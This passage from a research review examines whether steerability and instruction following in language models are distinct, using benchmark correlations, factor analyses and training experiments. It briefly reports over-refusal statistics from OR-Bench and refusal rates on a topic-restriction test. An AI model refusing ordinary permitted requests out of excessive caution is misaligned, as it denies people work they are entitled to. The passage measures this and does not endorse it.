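| DecodingTrust-Fair | Bias | Knowledge | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) |
| OR-Bench | Over-refusal | Reasoning, knowledge or comprehension | −0.62 to −0.52 (all three intervals below 0) |

BBQ includes questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. In DecodingTrust-Fair, models use facts such as age and education to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and they score lower if their predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may therefore do worse. Format could also contribute to the BBQ result, since BBQ and many of the reasoning benchmarks are multiple choice.

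*MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which sounds like a test of instruction following, shows a similar pattern. It turns cancer-care guidelines into 7,747 multiple-choice questions to test whether models can follow the guidelines. Across 25 models, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with IFEval and 0.85 with a test of medical knowledge. This makes sense because the standard version of the test leaves out the guideline, so the model has to recall or infer what the guideline recommends. With so few models, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.44 to 0.86 and 0.68 to 0.93, so the gap may be chance.

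IFEval is a good candidate for the relabelling test because Meta lists it under "Steerability" and most researchers list it under instruction following. The test would require scores from the same models on several other benchmarks of each kind. If IFEval correlated equally well with both groups, the choice of label would make no difference.

### What the study suggests about the two labels

Benchmark scores don't separate reasoning from knowledge, even though the definitions of those two differ at least as much as the definitions of instruction following and steerability. Definitions are therefore not a reliable guide to whether scores will separate two constructs. If steering by prompt behaves like most capabilities, a steerability benchmark would probably rank a varied set of models much as an instruction-following benchmark does.

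Refusal and over-refusal are a better comparison for one part of steerability, the absence of side effects. Over-refusal benchmarks penalise excessive caution, which refusal benchmarks ignore or even reward. Chang and colleagues designed their rewriting test for a similar reason. A heavy rewrite is more likely than a light one to pass a check for "more formal", but also more likely to change other things. If models differ mainly in how heavily they rewrite, ranking them by pass rate will give a different order from ranking them by fewest side effects.

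Steerability could also turn out to be like bias, a single label for tests that have little in common. Asking whether it differs from instruction following would then be premature, because each kind of steerability test would need its own comparison.

Low agreement isn't always a fault, though. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not correlate with one another. Steering error also combines separate parts, miscalibration and side effects. If steerability is just the name for that combination, its parts need not correlate either, and a researcher would learn more by comparing each part with instruction following separately.

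The findings do not seem to depend on the age of the models, which are no longer the best available. Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately on models released before October 2024 and on those released since. Eight of the nine main results held in both groups. The ninth, that OR-Bench fits its own label best, had the same direction in both groups but was too uncertain to count as holding.

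### Scores for both labels on the same models

No published study appears to report a correlation between instruction following and steerability. However, *Steer Model beyond Assistant* gives scores on IFEval and four steering tests for the same five models, enough to calculate rough correlations.

The paper treats IFEval as instruction following because its constraints rarely conflict with a model's training as a helpful assistant. It calls the other four "counter-prior steering" because they require the model to act against that training:

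- **Persona:** the test by Miehling and colleagues with a single persona statement, adding the shifts towards and away from the trait.
- **Staying on topic:** whether a model told to act as, say, a medical assistant answers medical questions and refuses others. The score is the harmonic mean of the two rates.
- **Weak student:** the model's accuracy on maths problems when told to answer as a student who is bad at maths. Lower is better.
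- **Reading level:** how many school grades the text is from the target when the model writes as someone aged 6, 12, 18 or 25. Lower is better.

| Model | IFEval, strict (%) | Persona | Staying on topic | Weak student (%) | Reading level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.8 | 0.60 | 51.8 | 88.0 | 2.80 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66.9 | 0.69 | 54.1 | 91.0 | 3.36 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.3 | 0.76 | 50.2 | 94.5 | 2.74 |
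| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 | 0.76 | 17.6 | 43.0 | 1.66 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 78.9 | 0.83 | 45.7 | 19.0 | 3.13 |
| **Rank correlation with IFEval** | | **0.97** | **−0.80** | **0.60** | **0.20** |

In the last row, a positive correlation means that models that do better on IFEval also do better on the steering test. The correlations range from nearly perfect agreement to nearly the reverse order, so whether IFEval predicts steerability depends heavily on the steering test. Small changes to a test also affect the correlation. With five persona statements instead of one, it drops to 0.67, mostly because the top four models are then within 0.02 of one another. With a different formula for reading level, it drops from 0.20 to 0.

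The four steering tests also correlate poorly with one another, averaging −0.23, compared with an average of 0.24 between them and IFEval. Without the topic test, which is an outlier, the averages are 0.21 and 0.59. If counter-prior steering were a single ability distinct from instruction following, the steering tests should correlate more with each other than with IFEval, but in this tiny sample they correlate less.

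The topic test is also hard to classify because its system prompt tells the model to refuse off-topic questions, which many people would call an instruction. Llama 3.1 8B had the second-best IFEval score but refused only 18% of ordinary off-topic questions and 1% of those written to get around the restriction. Its low refusal rates may show that how well a model follows instructions depends on the instruction, rather than that steerability is a separate ability.

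Five models are too few to settle any of this. Three of them are different sizes of Qwen2.5, and with so few models, a single one can change a correlation completely. Two unrelated tests would agree as closely as IFEval and the persona test do about one time in 60, and the four steering tests gave four chances to find such a match. The IFEval scores are also unusual because the researchers had GPT-4o split each prompt into a system prompt with the constraints and a user prompt with the task.

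There is even less evidence for steering error. Chang and colleagues report no IFEval scores, but Meta's model card lists them for some of the same models. The 70B version of Llama 3.1 did better than the 8B version on both IFEval and miscalibration, whereas overall steering error barely improved with model size. This fits the idea that side effects are the part of steerability that instruction-following scores miss. But small differences in steering error between models also weaken its correlations with other scores, so a low correlation with IFEval would be weak evidence that steerability is distinct.

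The correlation between two tests can be fairly low even when both measure instruction following. Dong and colleagues required models to pass ten versions of each IFEval prompt. Among the 13 open models that did best on this stricter test, the rank correlation with the ordinary IFEval score is only about 0.7. Selecting the top half of the models lowers the correlation, because those models are more alike than the full set. Even so, a steerability benchmark that correlated with IFEval at 0.7 among similar models would agree with IFEval about as well as the stricter test does.

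A researcher could get a much better estimate with fairly little computing. Desai and colleagues have released their answers and scores for all 53 models and suggest that others run new benchmarks on some of the same models. Their whole study took about 1,050 hours on H200 chips, or roughly 19 hours per benchmark. Steerability tests that require long rewrites would take longer, but a researcher could add several benchmarks for each label and compare them with the existing ones for reasoning, knowledge and refusal.

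## What factor analyses of benchmark results show

Instruction-following scores tend to rise and fall with scores on mathematics, coding and most other tests, so a high IFEval score may be weak evidence about instruction following in particular. Factor analysis estimates how much of a test's score depends on what all the tests share, and whether anything systematic is left over. Two large analyses from 2026 each include a test of instruction following but none of steerability, so they can't compare the two constructs directly. They can help show whether instruction following differs from general ability at all. If it doesn't, the question becomes whether steerability differs from general ability.

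### From correlations to factors

Factor analysis treats each score as a weighted sum of unobserved factors, plus an error:

score = average + loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + … + error

Each benchmark has its own average and loadings, and each model has its own factor values. Suppose three benchmarks, for mathematics, coding and instruction following, depend on one factor, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. If the factor and the scores all have a standard deviation of 1, a model one standard deviation above average on the factor should score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 standard deviations above average on the three benchmarks. The correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, which is 0.72 for mathematics and coding, 0.54 for mathematics and instruction following, and 0.48 for coding and instruction following.

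The software calculates the loadings from the correlations alone. The square of the mathematics loading is 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48, or 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. A squared loading is also the share of a test's variance that the factor explains. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 36%, which average 60%. Researchers who report that one factor explains 60% of the variance mean this average.

The remaining 64% of the variance in instruction-following scores, which the analysis labels error, combines random noise with any ability that only this test measures. A second instruction-following test would help to separate the two. If it also had a loading of 0.6, the single factor would predict a correlation of 0.36 between the tests. If they correlated at 0.70 instead, they would have to share something else, and the analysis would need a second factor. An analysis with only one instruction-following test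 cannot detect this.

In exploratory factor analysis, every benchmark may load on every factor, and the researcher interprets each factor afterwards from the benchmarks that load on it. Parallel analysis, a common way to choose the number of factors, keeps only those that explain more variance than factors from random data of the same size. Confirmatory factor analysis fixes some loadings at zero in advance, so the model can fail to fit the data. A one-factor model of three benchmarks is a poor test because its three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations exactly.

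### The bifactor model

In a bifactor model, each item loads on a general factor and on one specific factor, which is usually the factor for its own benchmark. For items that a model passes or fails, the formula is the one from item response theory with the ability split in two:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₀g + a₁s − b))

Here g is the model's general ability, s is its specific ability on that benchmark, b is the item's difficulty, and a₀ and a₁ set how much each ability matters.

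Suppose a₀ and a₁ are both 1 and b is 0. Model A has a general ability of 1 and a specific ability of 0 on IFEval, and model B has the reverse. Both pass 73% of the IFEval items. On a mathematics benchmark where both have a specific ability of 0, model A still passes 73%, but model B passes only 50%. The same IFEval score can therefore come from general ability or from ability specific to IFEval.

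The standard bifactor model assumes that its factors are uncorrelated, so an IFEval factor will be separate from general ability however closely instruction following and general ability are actually related. The useful results are how reliably the items measure the IFEval factor, and whether that factor varies with model size and training in the same way as the general factor.

### The first studies

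Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, ran an exploratory analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of ordinary text) and reasoning, explained 82% of the variance.

The three-factor model fitted badly, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.70. The CFI measures how much better a model reproduces the correlations than one in which nothing correlates, and researchers usually want at least 0.95 out of 1. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit with only 29 language models, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples and found nearly the same three factors.

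Instruction tuning correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and −0.50 with the language modelling factor, which suggested that training can raise one ability while lowering another. The reasoning result depends heavily on OpenAI's two largest InstructGPT models, versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They scored 3.11 and 3.58 on that factor, and no other model scored above 1.04. At the three smaller sizes, InstructGPT and GPT-3 scored within 0.05 of each other on reasoning. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on language modelling at all three of those sizes, but not at the largest.

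None of the 27 tasks tested instruction following or steerability. As Burnell and colleagues point out, the result of a factor analysis depends on the tasks in it, and an ability that no task measures cannot show up as a factor.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a counterpart to the general factor in human intelligence tests. In their subtitle, they ask whether such a factor indicates general intelligence or achievement, the two terms Kelley used to illustrate the jangle fallacy.

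A general factor also appears in tests in Danish. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024) compared models on eight tasks, including a citizenship test and news summaries. The first principal component, which is closely related to the first factor, accounted for 75% of the variance. In a simple regression, instruction tuning was associated with a gain of about 15 points on their 100-point index, about the same as adding 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) at half a point per billion. The gain was this large even though they had worded the prompts so that models without instruction tuning could also answer. When a sample mixes tuned and untuned models, part of the general factor may be the ability to do what a prompt asks.

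### One factor behind ten benchmarks

The models in those studies are now old. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran an exploratory factor analysis on ten benchmarks, using scores for 156 models from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance.

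| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 0.926 |
| SciCode | Programming for science | 0.922 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 |
| **IFBench** | **Instruction following** | **0.861** |
| Terminal Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 0.834 |
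| MMLU Pro | Questions from many academic subjects | 0.825 |
| τ-Bench | Helping simulated customers | 0.818 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 0.768 |

IFBench is in the middle of the list, with a higher loading than MMLU Pro. The loadings imply a correlation of about 0.81 between IFBench and GPQA Diamond (0.861 × 0.943), although IFBench tests unusual constraints on wording and GPQA Diamond tests physics, chemistry and biology. The 156 models' scores on science questions therefore predict their IFBench scores fairly well.

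Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that many benchmarks measure the same construct, but their data can't establish this for instruction following. IFBench is the only instruction-following test among their ten benchmarks, and it could not form a separate factor without a second such test. A separate instruction-following ability that correlated strongly with general ability would also produce the result they found, in which IFBench has a slightly lower loading.

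The general factor explains 74% of the variance in IFBench scores (0.861²). Random error probably can't account for all of the other 26%. The score of a model that passes half of the 300 prompts has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. If we assume that scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across models, error of this size would make up only about 4% of the variance. The rest of the 26% could come from a separate ability to follow instructions, or from quirks of IFBench such as its heavy use of counting.

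A single factor for these ten benchmarks also doesn't mean that every possible test would load on it. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three neuropsychology tests and gave them to ten models. Scores on an image version of Raven's matrices, a puzzle in which the model must complete a pattern, correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With only ten models, that estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −0.57 to 0.68. A steerability test could likewise be independent of the general factor, but finding out would require a factor analysis that includes one.

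### Six structures for six benchmarks

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, could look for a separate instruction-following factor because they had the models' answers to individual items. Their data cover more than 4,000 models submitted by March 2025 to the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. The six benchmarks are IFEval, MATH (only the hardest problems), MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BBH and MuSR. BBH is a set of 23 difficult tasks, mostly reasoning. MuSR tests "soft" reasoning, in which a model combines several pieces of information without strict logical rules.

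Because fitting a model to more than 20,000 items at once was impractical, Hardy and colleagues drew a small random set of items from each benchmark, fitted six competing structures to the sample, and repeated this 400 times. They also hid some of the answers and used the AUC to measure how well each structure predicted them (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). As a control, they shuffled the items among the benchmarks and fitted the structures again.

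| Structure | Assumption | CFI | CFI with shuffled items | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Each benchmark has its own factor, unrelated to the others | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| General factor | One factor covers everything | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | Benchmark factors correlate only because a general factor affects them all | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | Benchmark factors may correlate freely | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
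| Bifactor | Each item depends on a general factor and an unrelated benchmark factor | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but benchmark factors may correlate with each other | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

A structure with independent factors fits the correlations very badly, so the six benchmarks clearly have a lot in common. It still predicts hidden answers as well as any other structure, because a model's other IFEval answers are enough to predict a hidden IFEval answer, whether or not IFEval is related to mathematics. The CFI, which measures fit to the correlations, is therefore more useful here than the AUC, which measures prediction of hidden answers, for deciding whether benchmarks measure different things.

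Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure because it both fits the correlations and predicts hidden answers well. The correlated bifactor fits better but predicts much worse, which they see as a sign that it is too flexible. No structure reaches a CFI of 0.95, but they argue that such cut-offs come from studies with a few hundred participants and may not suit thousands of models. They also find that every structure underestimates how strongly items from different benchmarks are related.

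The correlated-factors structure predicts poorly, which is puzzling because the hierarchical structure is a special case of it, fits almost as well and predicts far better. The way the software estimated each model's factor values may be partly responsible. The poor predictions are unfortunate because correlated factors would be the natural way to represent two constructs that are distinct but overlap.

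The shuffled results show that good fit does not by itself show that a model's factors are meaningful. After shuffling, the "IFEval" group contains a random mixture of science questions, mathematics problems and instructions, so its factor has no sensible interpretation. The bifactor model still has a CFI of 0.80, which is higher than that of a single general factor and about the same as that of correlated factors with the items correctly grouped. Much of its advantage over a single factor therefore comes from having more adjustable parameters.

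Shuffling does lower the bifactor CFI by 0.046, with a standard error of 0.005, so the benchmark labels carry some information. Hardy and colleagues conclude that labels only partly explain what items share beyond general ability. They suggest that other influences affect results across benchmarks, possibly including the tendency to stick to a required format. If so, a simple kind of instruction following would affect scores on tests with different labels.

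Reliability gives better evidence for an instruction-following factor. In the bifactor structure, the IFEval factor had a reliability of 0.68 and the MATH factor 0.62, while the other four had 0.29 or less. IFEval items therefore share something beyond general ability that the analysis can measure fairly well, which is not true of MuSR or GPQA items.

### What changes the IFEval factor

Hardy and colleagues then tested which features of a model predict its position on each factor, allowing for differences between the people and companies that submitted models. The table shows some of the results, in units of roughly one standard deviation. The number in brackets is the estimate's reliability, which is close to 1 if the estimate barely changes from one sample of items to another.

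| Feature | General | IFEval | MATH | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many parameters | 1.05 (0.97) | −0.08 (0.39) | 0.13 (0.18) | 0.04 (0.07) |
| Chat template | −0.22 (0.86) | 1.82 (0.99) | 0.29 (0.86) | −1.03 (0.47) |
| Chat model | −1.05 (0.64) | −0.84 (0.72) | −0.92 (0.79) | 0.52 (0.36) |
| Tuned for one domain | −1.16 (0.98) | −0.80 (0.95) | −0.43 (0.86) | 0.39 (0.45) |
| Pretrained only | −1.19 (0.76) | −0.86 (0.91) | −0.61 (0.87) | 0.70 (0.80) |

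Larger models have much more general ability but no more of whatever is specific to IFEval (−0.08). They still tend to get higher IFEval scores, because IFEval items also depend on general ability.

Models with a chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply, score 1.82 units higher on the IFEval factor and slightly lower on the general factor. Model size is associated with the general factor but hardly at all with the IFEval factor. If IFEval measured only general ability, each feature should affect both factors similarly. This is the strongest evidence from factor analysis that a score on an instruction-following test partly reflects something distinct from general ability.

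It is harder to say whether that something is the ability to follow instructions. Hardy and colleagues treat the chat template as a sign of instruction tuning, but it also describes how the test presented its prompts. The other rows suggest that presentation matters. All three types of model have negative coefficients, so the differences between them are easier to interpret than the coefficients themselves. Without the template, chat models and models with only pretraining score almost the same on the IFEval factor, at −0.84 and −0.86. With it, chat models rise to 0.98. Almost the entire gap between chat models and pretrained ones is therefore associated with the template. Some chat models may follow instructions poorly on this test just because the prompts lacked the markup used in their training.

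The MATH column raises a similar doubt. In every row except the first, the MATH factor moves in the same direction as the IFEval factor. Mathematics problems have little to do with word limits or banned commas, but IFEval and MATH both require written answers, while the other four benchmarks are mostly multiple choice. Part of the IFEval factor could be skill at producing a usable written answer. Alternatively, developers who tune models to follow instructions may also tune them for mathematics.

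When a factor is drawn from one benchmark, the analysis cannot separate the trait from the method used to measure it. The IFEval factor includes everything IFEval's items share beyond general ability: explicit constraints, written answers and scoring by a program. Separating trait from method would require other instruction-following tests scored in other ways, such as InFoBench, which uses a model judge. If their items loaded on the same factor as IFEval's, calling it "instruction following" would be much more convincing.

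The chat template lowers the MuSR factor by 1.03, and Hardy and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off in which training a model to follow instructions impairs its soft reasoning. They also found that most factor structures overestimated how closely MuSR and IFEval items are related, which is consistent with such a trade-off.

The estimated effect on MuSR is too unstable to support a strong conclusion. Reliability is β² / (β² + τ²), where β is the effect and τ is its standard deviation across samples of items. For IFEval, a reliability of 0.99 implies a τ of only about 0.2. For MuSR, 0.47 implies a τ of about 1.1, slightly larger than the effect. If the effects followed a normal distribution, the template would appear to raise the factor in about one in six samples of MuSR items. The MuSR factor is also poorly measured. There may still be a real trade-off, but a training experiment would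 be a far better way to find it.

Another analysis in the same paper, which uses whole benchmark scores and makes no assumptions about latent factors, also suggests that tuning matters more for some abilities than for others. Hardy and colleagues divided the variance in scores among several sources. The type of tuning and the way people ran the model explained 1.9% of the variance on their own, and another 4.9% through effects that differed by benchmark. These choices have more to do with which benchmarks a model does well on than with how well it does overall. Both shares are small next to the 43% explained by differences in benchmark difficulty.

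These results are all observational. Developers choose which models to tune and how, and the people who submit models also supply many of the labels, sometimes wrongly. The 4,000 models are far from independent because many are modified or merged copies of a few originals. The regression partly adjusts for this, but the comparison of the six structures does not. Hardy and colleagues add that bifactor models of human test scores tend to exaggerate the general factor, and that nobody has checked whether they do so for language models.

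The sample also helps explain why IFEval looks more distinct here than IFBench does among the 156 models. The leaderboard includes many models that never had instruction tuning, and the average model passed only 42% of IFEval items. Most models on Artificial Analysis are commercial or widely used, so nearly all of them have probably had extensive instruction tuning. Instruction following will stand out more as a separate ability when some models lack it than when all have been trained in it. Both results could be correct if instruction following varies separately from general ability among early or amateur models but mostly tracks it among the leading ones.

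### Whether the general factor is model size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is often a proxy for model size. Psychologists developed factor analysis for people, who have no counterpart to a parameter count. When researchers apply it to language models without including size, anything that grows with size ends up in one dominant factor. They then interpret that factor as an ability, although it mostly reflects the size the developer chose.

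If two abilities each correlate at 0.7 with the logarithm of model size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7). An ordinary factor analysis would attribute this correlation to general ability, even though two models of the same size could be good at different things.

Kearns's remedy is the structured capabilities model, which has two steps. In simplified form:

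ability = slope × log(size) + remainder

score = average + loading × ability + error

The first equation comes from scaling laws, which predict performance from size, and the second comes from factor analysis. Kearns fitted the structured model to results on the BBH tasks. It fit them better than an ordinary factor model did, after adjusting for the number of adjustable parameters, and the dominant factor disappeared. Kearns also compared it with a method that predicts new scores from principal components instead of size. That method ignores measurement error, so it tends to fit noise. The structured model was more accurate at predicting scores on tasks outside the fitted data.

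*AI Cartography* supports part of this argument, since it found that a tenfold increase in parameters raises the general factor by about one standard deviation. But size can't be the whole explanation. Burnell and colleagues found that size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension and about 0.5 with the other two factors, so it accounted for between a quarter and a half of the variance in each. Holm and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between size and their Danish ranking. Llama 3.3 70B also beat the much larger Llama 3.1 405B on both IFEval and MATH, presumably because Meta had improved its training. Differences in developers' skill and data could create a general factor even among models of identical size.

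Many developers keep parameter counts secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 75% in the analysis of 156 models comes from size. Kearns's data also don't include an instruction-following test. The argument still makes a high loading like IFBench's less informative about what instruction following is. Such a loading may show that larger and better-trained models follow instructions better, without showing that following instructions and answering science questions draw on the same ability.

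### Where steerability might fit

When Chang and colleagues tested steering with rewriting tasks, larger models caused about as many side effects as smaller ones, and the IFEval factor likewise has almost no relation to model size. This similarity doesn't show that avoiding side effects and the specific part of instruction following are the same thing, because the factors for BBH, GPQA, MATH and MuSR also have almost no relation to size, and they are clearly not all one ability. Only the MMLU-Pro factor clearly grew with size, by 0.52 for a tenfold increase, perhaps because larger models can store more facts.

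Testing directly whether steerability is distinct from instruction following would require a bifactor analysis of several tests of each, along with some mathematics and knowledge benchmarks to define the general factor. If steerability is distinct, the steering tests should share a factor beyond general ability that the instruction-following tests do not load on.

Researchers would also have to repeat the analysis with the items shuffled, because a separate steerability factor could fit well even if its items were a random mixture. Evidence that the factor responded to training in its own way would be more convincing than good fit. The IFEval factor is credible mostly because model size and chat templates affect it differently from the general factor, and a steerability factor would similarly need to behave differently from both of those factors.

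## Whether changing one ability changes the other

Two attributes can correlate and still be distinct. Height and weight correlate across adults, but a diet changes a person's weight without changing their height. Evidence about the effects of changing an attribute is central to Denny Borsboom's causal account of validity, which Freiesleben thought too hard to apply to language models. On that account, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the test's scores. If IFEval and a steerability benchmark measure the same attribute, anything that changes the attribute should change both scores.

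Correlations across models can't show whether changing one ability changes the other, because the models differ in size, data and developer. An experiment can compare a model with an altered copy of itself, which has the same size and pretraining. Even then, a change in only one score can be misleading. The other test may be less sensitive, or the alteration may have broken something that only one test needs, such as the ability to write coherent paragraphs. Two experiments are more convincing if one changes only the instruction-following score and the other changes only the steerability score. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and look for it by comparing patients with different brain injuries.

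### Instruction tuning and steering by example

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested what instruction tuning does to in-context steerability, which it defines as the ability to use information in the prompt to override a model's expectations and match a new source of outputs. For example, a model can predict a person's next survey answer much better if it uses that person's earlier answers. Examples in a prompt often serve a different purpose, to bring out an ability the model already has. A few labelled film reviews show a model that its task is to classify reviews, but the right label for the next review doesn't depend on them.

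Their test collection has more than 90 tasks of the second kind, including survey answers, individual people's ratings and draws from random distributions. They compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt described a task and gave examples, and the model had to predict the next output. They tested the instruction-tuned versions with three prompt formats and counted only the best result.

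Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 comparisons, raised it in 7 and made no significant difference in 33. (The paper gives the total as 76, but these counts add up to 75.) Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, a task close to what developers train chat models for. On eight ordinary benchmarks, with examples in the same format, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. These benchmarks are an imperfect control because a model can do well on them while ignoring the examples.

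Sorensen and colleagues also ran IFEval on the same models. The table shows those scores beside the averages for five multiple-choice steering tasks. The third version of each model is the pretrained model after Spectrum Tuning, the researchers' own method.

| Model | Version | IFEval (%) | Steering accuracy (%) | Steering loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Pretrained | 43.6 | 42.0 | 1.53 |
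| | Instruction-tuned | 80.6 | 42.7 | 5.08 |
| | Spectrum-tuned | 40.7 | 43.0 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3 14B | Pretrained | 72.6 | 45.4 | 1.56 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 87.1 | 44.1 | 4.41 |
| | Spectrum-tuned | 71.2 | 46.7 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pretrained | 29.6 | 40.5 | 1.64 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 79.3 | 41.1 | 1.69 |
| | Spectrum-tuned | 37.7 | 40.8 | 1.31 |

Instruction tuning raised IFEval scores by 14 to 50 points. Average accuracy on the five steering tasks barely changed, so the harm found in the wider collection appears here only in the loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. Gemma's average loss corresponds to a probability of about 22% before instruction tuning and 0.6% after it. The tuned model's first choice was right about as often as before, but the model gave almost no probability to any other answer.

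Whether that counts as poor steerability depends on the definition. A researcher simulating a varied group of survey respondents would notice the difference, though a user who wants one best guess would not. Sorensen and colleagues include good calibration in their definition for this reason. In a separate test, they gave the model a description of a situation but no examples, then compared its answer probabilities with a target distribution, such as the spread of opinion in a country. Instruction tuning made the match worse in 20 of 21 comparisons.

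Spectrum Tuning is close to the reverse experiment. It trains a pretrained model on sequences of examples from one source, in random order, and computes the loss only on the outputs. On tasks from sources not used in training, it lowered the multiple-choice loss in 14 of 15 comparisons, though accuracy stayed the same in 10. IFEval scores fell slightly for Gemma and Qwen and rose by 8 points for Llama, a much smaller gain than Llama got from instruction tuning. The spectrum-tuned models also tended to miss requirements such as "in five words".

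The two kinds of training together come close to a double dissociation, but the evidence is weaker because "instruction tuning" may cover more than practice on instructions. The tuned versions are the developers' finished chat models, which have usually also had reinforcement learning and preference training. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on whichever output earns the most reward. If so, practice at following instructions may be harmless and a later stage of training may do the damage, but nobody measured the models between stages.

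Part of the IFEval gain may also come from the test conditions, because the pretrained and tuned models were run with different settings. Hardy and colleagues found that, on their IFEval factor, most of the gap between chat and pretrained models was associated with the chat template.

The damage is also reversible. When Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to the instruction-tuned versions, the steering loss fell from 2.6 to 1.08 times that of the standard Spectrum-tuned models. The results do not include IFEval scores for these models. A high score would show that one model can have both abilities and that the usual trade-off comes from how developers train models.

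### Training on steering error

Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B directly on their own measure of steerability. The model rewrote texts on request and received a higher reward for a smaller steering error (the distance between the text the user asked for and the text the model wrote). To keep the problem simple, they measured only reading difficulty and formality, and each training request asked for a change in one of them. The table gives average results on 1,024 requests to rewrite texts the model had not trained on.

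| Version of the model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects (orthogonality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Untrained, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Rewarded for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Rewarded for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Rewarded for few side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full steering error reduced that error by 60%, and a single attempt by the trained model beat the best of 128 attempts by the untrained model. Nearly all of the gain came from changing the requested attribute by the right amount. Side effects made up about the same share of the change before and after training. The untrained model returned the source text unchanged for 135 of the 1,024 requests, which lowered its average share. If those copies count as zero, its average over the other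 requests was about 0.17, compared with 0.16 after training.

The trained model also handled requests to change both attributes, although its training had included none. Before training, requests that went against the usual link between difficulty and formality produced more side effects than requests that followed it, 0.330 compared with 0.216. After training, the figures were 0.317 and 0.322. Almost all of this change came from increased side effects on requests that followed the link, although Chang and colleagues interpret the closing gap as a sign that the model had learned to control each attribute separately.

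The last two rows of the table are more relevant to whether the constructs are distinct. Rewarding accuracy about the requested attribute more than doubled the side effects, and rewarding the absence of side effects made the model worse at producing the requested change. Training does nothing to preserve performance that the reward doesn't measure, so these results don't prove that two separate abilities are involved. But they do show that "steerability", even under one definition, has parts that training can push in opposite directions.

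The main results include no instruction-following scores from before or after the training. The training rewarded the model for doing more exactly what the prompt asked, so its IFEval scores should have risen at least a little if steerability and instruction following are one construct, and stayed the same if they are separate. Pyatkin and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, rewarding a model of the same size for satisfying checkable constraints, but they did not measure steering error. Scoring both groups' models on both tests would supply the missing measurements without new training.

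### Strengthening the system prompt

Other researchers change a model while it is running. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* compares the model's next-token scores under the user's system prompt with its scores under a default one, and exaggerates the difference. This strengthens the system prompt in nearly the same way as *DIAL* strengthens an instruction.

At a strength of 0, the model responds normally. The next table averages the results for the five models whose ordinary scores appeared earlier. The last column shows accuracy on maths problems when the system prompt told the model to act as a student who is good at maths. A drop in this accuracy suggests general damage, since the role requires correct answers.

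| Strength | IFEval, strict (%) | Persona steering | Maths as a good student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 0.73 | 90.2 |
| 1 | 73.0 | 0.79 | 87.9 |
| 2 | 67.5 | 0.83 | 77.7 |

At a strength of 1, IFEval and persona steering scores both improved in all five models. A shared ability would produce this result, but the method amplifies whatever the system prompt contains, so it would probably improve any score that depends on the prompt.

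Raising the strength from 1 to 2 lowered IFEval scores and increased persona steering in every model. The maths column suggests that this happened because too much strength makes the text less coherent, which is also the paper's explanation, rather than because the two abilities are dissociated. The persona test needs only a yes or a no, so incoherence that would ruin an essay with a word limit may not affect it. In *DIAL*, text also began to lose coherence above a setting equivalent to a strength of 1 here.

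### Changing activations

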